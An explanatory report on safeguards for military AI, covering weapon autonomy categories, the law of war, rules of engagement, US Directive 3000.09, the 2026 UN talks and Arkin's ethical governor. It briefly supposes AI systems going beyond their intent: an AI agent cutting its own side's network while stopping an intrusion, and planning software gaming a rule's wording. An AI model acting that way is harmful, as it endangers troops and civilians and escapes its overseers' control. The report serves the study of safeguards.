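# Safeguards for military AI: protecting civilians and the system's own side

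## The systems, the people at risk and the rules of war

Military AI is software that helps armed forces find, choose and attack targets, or plan such operations. Safeguards for military AI are the legal limits, orders, design features, tests and approvals through which a state tries to keep this software from harming the wrong people. Those people include civilians and the system's own side, meaning the troops, commanders, government, citizens and developers of the state that fields it.

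Such software is already used in large operations. In about the first week of the US strikes on Iran in 2026, American forces hit more than 2,000 targets, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. US Central Command, the headquarters in charge, said its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

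### Four kinds of system

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, sorts weapons in its Directive 3000.09 by what the human operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the machine's sophistication matters much less.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a person has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous, and so is the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone now flying in Ukraine. Once a person picks the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack on its own, including the final dive, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

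An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The category includes supervised weapons, whose operators can watch an engagement and halt it. The usual current example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack). Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no radio link to an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This description rests largely on Ukrainian intelligence. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, nobody has yet fielded full autonomy from start to finish, and Russia has come closest. However, the same paper elsewhere describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous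 systems.

Weapons with narrower autonomy have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. From the 1980s, the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switched that mode on.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that such software combines sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, the positions of friendly units and social media into one body of knowledge. It then makes suggestions suited to each user's job. An air defender sees possible threats and the units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner sees which units will soon run out of ammunition.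 The software can also automate some of the steps that follow a decision. *Beyond Targeting* reports that 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. This comparison covers only the number of staff, so it doesn't show how accurate the targeting was. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

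A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* credits "frontier AI companies" but does not name the models, so it is reasonable to infer, but not confirmed, that these agents run on language models. It also states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

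Other agents are closer to acting. US Army Cyber Command is training AI agents to run, defend and attack computer networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a person remains in the loop for all of this work and that his staff decide week by week what the agents may do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

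### Why the boundaries are disputed

A system's label helps determine which reviews it must pass before a force may use it, but the same machine can fall under different labels. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising. In 2023 its chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator must approve each engagement. By that account, the drone is semi-autonomous because its users choose to operate it that way, and a change in settings or orders could change its label. The classification of the Turkish Kargu-2 is also disputed. Its manufacturer says that a human operator conducts its strikes, but after a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces with no data link to anyone.

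The word "selected" raises a second difficulty. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a person selects a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected them. The Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must define such a group.

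The largest disagreement is over software. CSIS argues that a program that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones counts as an autonomous weapon as much as the drones do, if it can select targets and engage them without an operator. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would go further and extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

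Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that "select and engage", read loosely, would also cover a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. A rule that covers both the chatbot and an armed drone will probably suit neither. They propose a broad base definition with further terms added for each kind of system and use. This seems better for safeguards, provided that nobody treats software as harmless because a different machine fires, since a targeting error kills the same people whether it began in the drone or in a list that someone sent to it.

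Governments have also struggled to define these weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. By November, Lundgren and Wood reported that a United Nations expert group had agreed on one. It is close to the American wording but limited to systems capable of engaging a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider even this too broad, because it could cover an air defence system that shoots down a drone whose debris kills someone.

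### Who is at risk

Civilians face the more familiar danger. During the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions the strike and the Pentagon's investigation of it but does not attribute the strike to AI. Still, AI could produce such a result if an old record listed a building as part of a base. Targeting software that relied on the record might rank the building, attach coordinates and present it to an officer who has a few seconds to look. Several targeting experts hope the same technology could also help prevent such mistakes by automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging such a building for a person to check.

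A military AI system can also endanger its own side. In the simplest case, an air defence battery in automatic mode classifies a returning friendly aircraft as an incoming missile and fires at it. An AI agent can cause harm without any explosion. If it has authority over an army's network and is told to stop an intrusion, it might cut the connection that a headquarters needs to direct its troops. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that his company would not knowingly supply a product that puts American "warfighters and civilians at risk".

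### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war regardless of which side started it. The three rules that matter most for targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

Distinction means that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Article 48 of *Protocol 1* (1977) sets out the basic rule, and Articles 51 and 52 add detail. Under Article 51(3), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that an object must meet both conditions in Article 52 to be a lawful target. It must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer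 a definite military advantage at the time, so the status of a bridge, for example, can change within weeks.

A weapon can break this rule simply because it is too crude. One that fires at any movement, for example, cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter for the news site Task & Purpose, that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

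Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol contains the rule, and Article 57 repeats it as a duty of those who plan attacks. The Protocol sets no numerical ratio. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a strike may be unlawful even if by luck it kills no civilians, and may be lawful even if it kills many.

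Precautions are the practical duties in Article 57. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and warn civilians of an attack that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to fulfil when using a weapon that nobody can recall.

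As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed it without ratifying, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The treaty therefore did not bind either of the main adversaries in the war of 2026, but customary law did. A rule becomes custom when states follow it widely and consistently and accept it as law, and it then binds even states that never formally agreed to it, as an official of the International Committee of the Red Cross explained to the Charity & Security Network. Distinction, proportionality and the core precautions are all customary rules, though states outside the treaty can still argue over their exact wording.

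These rules give a state's own soldiers much less protection. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and a missile that hits a friendly aircraft by mistake fits that wording poorly. Those soldiers rely mainly on orders, safety procedures and engineering for protection.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a commander's orders on when, where, how and against whom force may be used. They may be stricter than the law but never looser. Political leaders and the highest military command usually approve them for an operation and pass them down the chain of command. Lower-level commanders may normally tighten them for their own units but must ask their superiors before loosening them. In a coalition, each state can add restrictions for its own troops.

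ROE can restrict an attack for reasons other than the law. The law may allow an attack on a bridge that enemy lorries use, but the ROE may forbid it because friendly troops will need to cross next week, or reserve the decision for a general because the bridge is near a neutral border. ROE also differ from a commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve, written so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. An intent such as "Open the road to the port by Friday" does not give anyone permission to shell the houses along the road.

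In a war, rules of engagement (ROE) may allow troops to attack members of an enemy force because of who they are, whatever they are doing. In other cases, permission depends on conduct, usually on whether someone has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own state, its forces, or other people and property that the ROE designate for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. An aircraft that fires on a ship has committed a hostile act. One that turns towards the ship, ignores radio warnings and locks a weapons radar onto it may be showing hostile intent, though none of these signs is conclusive on its own.

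Either a hostile act or hostile intent can justify self-defence, with no more force than is necessary to end the threat. Armed forces generally let a unit defend itself without waiting for permission, but states disagree about how close a threat must be before it counts as imminent. Permission to attack identified enemy forces and permission to act in self-defence are both difficult for software to apply. Recognising an enemy tank is a problem of perception, whereas recognising hostile intent requires a judgement about what another person is about to do.

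### The steps of a targeting decision

Armed forces often call the path from first detection to a completed strike the "kill chain". They divide it in various ways, but five steps cover it: find, identify, decide, strike and assess.

Finding means noticing something that may be a target. AI is well established here. Maven combines many streams of data to find possible targets, and Agent Network's agents search intelligence systems continuously.

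Distinction depends on correctly identifying what an object is. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, reported that under the doctrine AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected.

The next step is deciding whether to attack, with which weapon and when. This step includes the proportionality judgment and most of the choices that ROE reserve to particular commanders. Decision-support software now suggests which targets deserve priority and which units could strike them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The new doctrine describes current practice as a person starting the action,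 but it also covers possible systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. How much the person contributes depends partly on the pace. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams shared the work.

Software can also take over part of the strike itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a system that writes the order in the correct format and sends it to the unit that will fire. A drone such as the Bumblebee can complete the attack after its operator chooses the target. The duty to cancel an unlawful attack lasts through this step, for as long as someone can stop the weapon.

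After a strike, analysts assess whether the weapon hit its intended target, whether the target needs another strike, and whom else the attack harmed. CSIS urges the US military to use this stage to also analyze systematically, after each mission, how the AI behaved and where it failed. Mistakes in the assessment carry over into the next search for targets, because if analysts record a school as a destroyed barracks, the data will still list it as a barracks.

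## Deciding what the system must never do

### From a harm to a requirement

People who draw up safeguards start by listing the harms the system could do to the wrong people. They trace each harm back to the events that might lead to it, then write a requirement that would interrupt the sequence. For example, the system could kill children in a school because analysts had recorded the building as a barracks. A missing map check or an officer's hurried look could also contribute. A harm usually has several causes like these, and each needs its own requirement.

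A requirement is only useful if somebody can test it. No trial could show that a design satisfies "The system shall avoid harming civilians." A requirement such as "The software shall not propose a building whose record nobody has checked for 30 days" is narrow enough to test in an afternoon, by loading old records and seeing whether the software proposes those buildings. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, ranks the remedies for a hazard. Removing the hazard from the design comes first, followed by safety devices and warnings, with procedures and training last.

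The table below applies this method to an imaginary loitering drone used against air-defence radars. Like the Harpy, it searches for radar signals by itself and dives on one that matches its list. The numbers are illustrative.

| Harm | Cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone kills people who live near a radar. | After launch, the enemy moves the radar, or a decoy transmitter, into a village. | The drone attacks only inside areas that planners drew clear of housing, with a margin for blast and navigation error. | Testers place transmitters on both sides of the boundary and degrade the navigation. The drone must never dive on one outside. |
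| It destroys an airport's radar and endangers airliners. | The signal resembles a military one, or the signal list is out of date. | The drone treats every signal without a close match on the approved list as civilian, and never attacks the position of a known civilian radar. | Testers replay recordings of civilian radars, including types missing from the list. The drone must ignore them all. |
| It destroys a radar of its own side. | A friendly battery has moved, or an ally uses the same model as the enemy. | The drone will not launch with friendly positions more than an hour old. It avoids each position by the distance a battery could drive during the flight. | Testers load an old list, and the launch must fail. In a second trial a friendly battery moves while the drone is in the air. |
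| It hits whatever stands beside a radar that has gone silent. | The crew switches the radar off during the dive, and the drone steers on from memory. | If the signal disappears for two seconds, the drone climbs away and resumes its search. | Testers switch off the transmitter at many points in the dive, including the last one at which the drone can still pull up. |
| It attacks after a ceasefire. | Jamming cuts the radio link, so the order to stop never arrives. | The mission ends after 90 minutes, or after ten minutes without contact. The drone then disarms and comes down on empty ground. | Testers jam the radio and satellite navigation together, then check when and where the drone comes down. |
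| It attacks the troops who launched it. | An enemy forges commands or alters the software before delivery. | The drone accepts only authenticated commands, will not arm if its software has changed, and cannot arm near its launch point. | An independent team tries to forge commands and to load altered software. |

Several of these requirements make the drone a worse weapon. A radar crew that learns about the two-second rule can save itself by briefly switching the radar off. The attacker still benefits because a silent radar can't guide missiles, but the drone will destroy fewer radars than one that dives regardless. An enemy with a good jammer can also bring every drone down after ten minutes. Whoever writes the list has to decide how much of the weapon's usefulness to give up for each reduction in risk, and should record who accepted the remaining risk.

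The rows can also conflict. An operator needs the radio link to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but an enemy could send forged commands over the same link. One solution is for the drone to accept only radio commands that tighten its limits, such as an order to stop or to abandon a target. To loosen the limits, someone would have to change them on the drone itself before launch. An enemy who broke into the link could then make the drone call off its attack but could not send it against its owners.

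### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American developers can start such a list from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and sets the general requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central term is the unintended engagement, in which a weapon attacks somebody or something that its commanders or operators never meant to target. The definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. It therefore covers hitting a friendly aircraft as well as a civilian house.

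Under this definition, a weapon malfunctions when it departs from its commanders' intentions, so a drone that carries out an unlawful order as intended has not malfunctioned. The directive addresses that danger separately by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive's list of causes of failure can help fill in the second column of the table. It includes "human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, communications degradation, software coding errors" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It also includes "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain" and countermeasures such as "jamming, spoofing, decoys". (Spoofing means feeding a system false signals.) About half of these causes are deliberate enemy actions, so a weapon that behaves well on a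 test range without enemy interference has been tested against only some of them.

Four of the directive's requirements matter most for what a weapon must never do:

- **Human judgement.** The design must leave the people in charge with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack.
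- **Time and area.** The weapon must complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended.
- **When it cannot keep to those limits.** It must end the attack or get further input from an operator before it continues. The imaginary drone follows this rule when it loses contact and comes down.
- **Tampering.** Hardware and software need anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the damage that an unintended engagement or an intruder could do. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

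The directive asks developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. Its glossary adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That is sensible for a weapon, but the directive doesn't say what level is acceptable, which is the hardest number to set. A programme still has to decide, for example, whether hitting one wrong radar in a thousand is acceptable.

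Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Among other things, these officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that programmers can correct bad behaviour quickly. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can take a weapon outside its earlier approval and require a new review.

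Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select objects rather than people as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

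Whether the radar-hunting drone needs the review depends on how its targets are selected. If an operator selects one particular battery and the drone can attack nothing else, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the operator tells it to attack any radar of a certain model in the area, it needs the review, because the directive does not count "a general class of targets" as something a person has selected. A drone built to work both ways also needs the review, even if its developer promises that customers will use only the semi-autonomous mode.

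The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The design rules would still apply, but the senior officials would not have checked whether the weapon met them.

The directive also excludes some of the systems in which AI is advancing fastest. It does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover the agents that Army Cyber Command is training. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons either, which excludes targeting software unless one accepts CSIS's argument that such software is itself a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected more broadly, calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

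### The revision that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives little detail about the update's content. The update should lead to AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and must fit the memorandum's general policy.

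That policy could support either a looser directive or a stricter one. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and senior review is an obvious candidate for removal. It also tells them to make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is weaker than the 2023 rule for weapons, which requires the drone to stop or ask before it continues. Someone could satisfy the memorandum's definition by correcting the drone after a bad attack.

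It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. Just Security still described it as pending on 24 July. No revised text had appeared in news coverage by 2 December, three months after the deadline, though the department could have issued one without publicity. The 2023 text is therefore the latest publicly known version, and any changes since then are unknown.

Even written requirements may not reach the engineers. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who each worked on a Pentagon AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously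 after deployment. Ten is a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of the projects surveyed were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. Still, if a project's requirements leave out a harm, its tests probably will too. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO expected no improvement.

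### The Red Cross proposal and the UN elements

A directive binds only the department that issues it, and that department can rewrite it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments want a treaty. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restricting the rest.

In a working paper for the UN expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". These include tanks and missile launchers, but not objects that become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, such as a bridge that enemy lorries cross or a farmhouse where soldiers sleep. A machine can recognise a tank by its shape or a military radar by its signal, but its sensors are unlikely to show that soldiers slept in the farmhouse last night and have not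 left. Since 2021 the ICRC has also favoured limits on the duration, area and scale of an attack, much like those in the table.

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), its task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting possible contents for an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group's chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

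Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, summarises the adopted text in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The changes also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

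The two approaches agree that human control is necessary and that some systems are unacceptable, but they differ on how to tell which ones. The ICRC names properties that an engineer or inspector could check before the weapon is used in war, such as whether it targets people. Under the elements, the test is whether a system can comply with IHL, and each state will judge that for its own weapons. The ICRC had to propose its ban on targeting people as an addition to the draft, and the Human Rights Watch account mentions no such ban in the final version. Removing the word "predictability" took the text further from the ICRC's approach, because that word was the closest link to the first of the ICRC's two bans. The text also no longer mentions design and development, which makes it less useful to the people who write requirements years before anyone uses the weapon.

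### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with these elements. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention decides by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop the proposal.

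Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of the account relies on reported closed-door conversations between delegates. The majority gave up its demand for a "protocol", the convention's term for a binding addition, and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

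The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for two more years of work. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which may or may not be that of a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee.

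The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, but the American position is less absolute than Russia's conduct on the last night might suggest. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that at the September session Washington sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgement. This fits the US directive, in which "appropriate levels" of judgement can vary from weapon to weapon.

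Countries that want a treaty must now choose whether to negotiate for two more years under the same veto or hold talks elsewhere. Some observers and former officers recommend preparing for talks elsewhere. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines took that route in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, though the United States and Russia never joined. If a treaty on autonomous weapons were made the same way, the states that build many of them would probably also stay out.

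### Banning a class or limiting its use

The conference's president said that the next two years should clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention already contains both kinds of rule. It completely bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but only restricts where and how armed forces may use incendiary weapons.

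The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that target people. Whether a person is a lawful target can change in seconds, when a soldier drops a rifle or collapses from a wound, and software that recognises a uniform may miss the change. Limiting where and when the weapon operates does not solve this problem, because an enemy soldier may try to surrender even in an area that no civilian ever enters. A ban also applies before anyone builds the weapon, so no commander can relax it during a losing battle. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a prohibition, weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

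Those who prefer limits to bans point out that the danger of many weapons depends on where people use them. The same radar-hunting drone may threaten almost no civilians over open sea and a great many over a city. A ban that prevented its use over the city would also deny it to a fleet at sea, and a carelessly worded ban could prohibit air defences that protect troops and towns. Limits can vary with the circumstances and improve as the technology does. The states that own the weapons are also more likely to accept limits. The White House argued in NSPM-11 that competitors already use autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and a government that believes this will not readily give up a whole class of its own systems.

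Each approach has a practical weakness. A ban depends on a definition, and a software update can quickly change whether a drone meets it without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. Limits depend on the people who set them for each mission, who are under pressure to win.

The ICRC's mixture of bans and limits seems the most defensible, because it reserves bans for cases where limits would not help. The drone in the table would probably be lawful under it, provided its behaviour was predictable enough, since an air-defence radar is a military object by nature. However, a ban on targeting people would not protect everyone near that radar, because a drone aimed at the transmitter would still kill the crew beside it and anybody walking past.

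## Turning rules of engagement into rules a machine can check

Bans and limits protect people only if the machine can apply them. Putting them in a usable form was fairly easy for the imaginary radar-hunting drone, because its requirements dealt with distances, minutes and radio signals. Rules of engagement are harder, because officers write them in ordinary language for other officers, change them from one operation to the next and trust readers to fill the gaps. Before software can follow such a rule, someone has to turn it into conditions that are either true or false, and an engineer then has to build a component that checks them before the weapon fires.

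### The ethical governor

The best-known design for this component is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built in simulation in 2009. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe bounds.

The ethical governor sits between the controller, which selects an armed robot's next action, and the hardware that carries it out. Whenever the controller proposes a lethal response, the governor checks whether it belongs to the set of permitted lethal responses. If it does not, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot continues its mission without firing. Because the governor is a separate part, engineers can add it to a controller that has no other means of reasoning about rules.

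The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint. This is the one that protects cultural sites:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A text explaining that the law forbids attacks on cultural property, including religious buildings |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

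"TargetDiscriminated" means the system has identified the target with enough certainty. The descriptions let a human operator see which rule stopped an attack and why. Another field sorts the constraints by principle, such as discrimination (the designers' word for distinction) or proportionality, and this determines the order in which the software processes them.

A constraint whose logical form is true either forbids lethal force (a prohibition) or requires it (an obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged"). The governor lets the robot fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the robot cannot attack something merely because nobody has forbidden it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that this makes responsibility easier to assign, because the people who write the mission must state exactly what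 they want the robot to attack.

Constraints that encode the law of war stay in long-term memory, since they rarely change. Changing them requires two-key permission, meaning two authorised people must each approve. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

The governor also needs facts. The robot's sensors assign each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, and planners set the minimum certainty before the mission. A separate module combines the sensor data with maps and mission orders to produce statements such as "target within kill zone", the kill zone being an area where the orders allow attacks. It rebuilds this list every time the controller proposes an action. The checks then run in a fixed order:

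1. Confirm that commanders have authorised lethal force, that military necessity exists and that someone has accepted responsibility.
2. Compare the certainty about the target with the minimum. If it is too low, hold fire. The robot may move to get a better view.
3. Test every active prohibition. If one applies, block the attack and report which one it was, so that the planning software or a commander can try something else. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, ask friendly troops to take a prisoner.
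4. Test the obligations. If none applies, hold fire and continue the mission.
5. Search for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm acceptable. If there are none, hold fire.
6. Fire.

The report in step 3 can help the planner find a better plan, because it identifies the rule that blocked the last one. But the planner could also use the report to find a plan that satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

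### The search for a proportionate attack

The search in step 5 begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software finds every release position from which that weapon would succeed and discards those that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, then keeps the position with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of this importance, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

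A table decides how much is too much. It matches the military necessity of the target, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), to the collateral damage that the governor will allow:

| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
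| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers described these values as purely hypothetical and made up the weapon data. Even so, the table leaves a lot to whoever assigns the necessity number. At level 5 it allows any amount of collateral damage, so when a planner gives a target the top priority, only the prohibitions still limit the attack. Under the law, proportionality limits attacks on even the most valuable target.

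### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. They gave the drone a controller that tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

In one case the drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral. They are inside a kill zone and the drone has identified them with enough certainty, but they are in a cemetery, which the governor's data list as a cultural landmark. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor suppresses it under the cultural prohibition and reports the reason. Arkin and his co-authors based the scene on a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the software reproduced a decision that people had already made.

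In the other case, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition protects the convoy, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the software looks for a position from which to release a GBU-12 bomb. It rejects one position that would damage the hospital, which a prohibition forbids, and others that would damage the apartment building, because the target is not important enough to justify that much harm. It finally finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allows limited harm for this target, so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb.

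The hospital is protected by a hard constraint, which rules out any option that violates it, however much that option would gain. Harm to the apartment building counts more like a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. If the convoy had been a level 5 target, the software would still have looked for the least harmful position, but it could have accepted one that damaged the apartments.

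The taxi example shows a weakness in the search. As written, the algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes, without checking whether a less effective one would spare more people. In the designers' invented data, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. Four Hellfires would together have had about a 59% chance, if the shots were independent, with far less danger to the taxi. A commander might reasonably have rejected those odds, but the duty of precaution requires somebody to consider the option.

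The cases also show how much a translator can change a rule without meaning to. The cultural rule's description forbids only attacking a protected site, but the rule itself is stricter and forbids firing at a target near one. The hospital rule forbids damaging the hospital, and the convoy would have been safe if the team had worded it like the cultural rule. If they had instead worded the cultural rule like the hospital one, the drone might have searched for a way to kill the mourners without damaging the graves.

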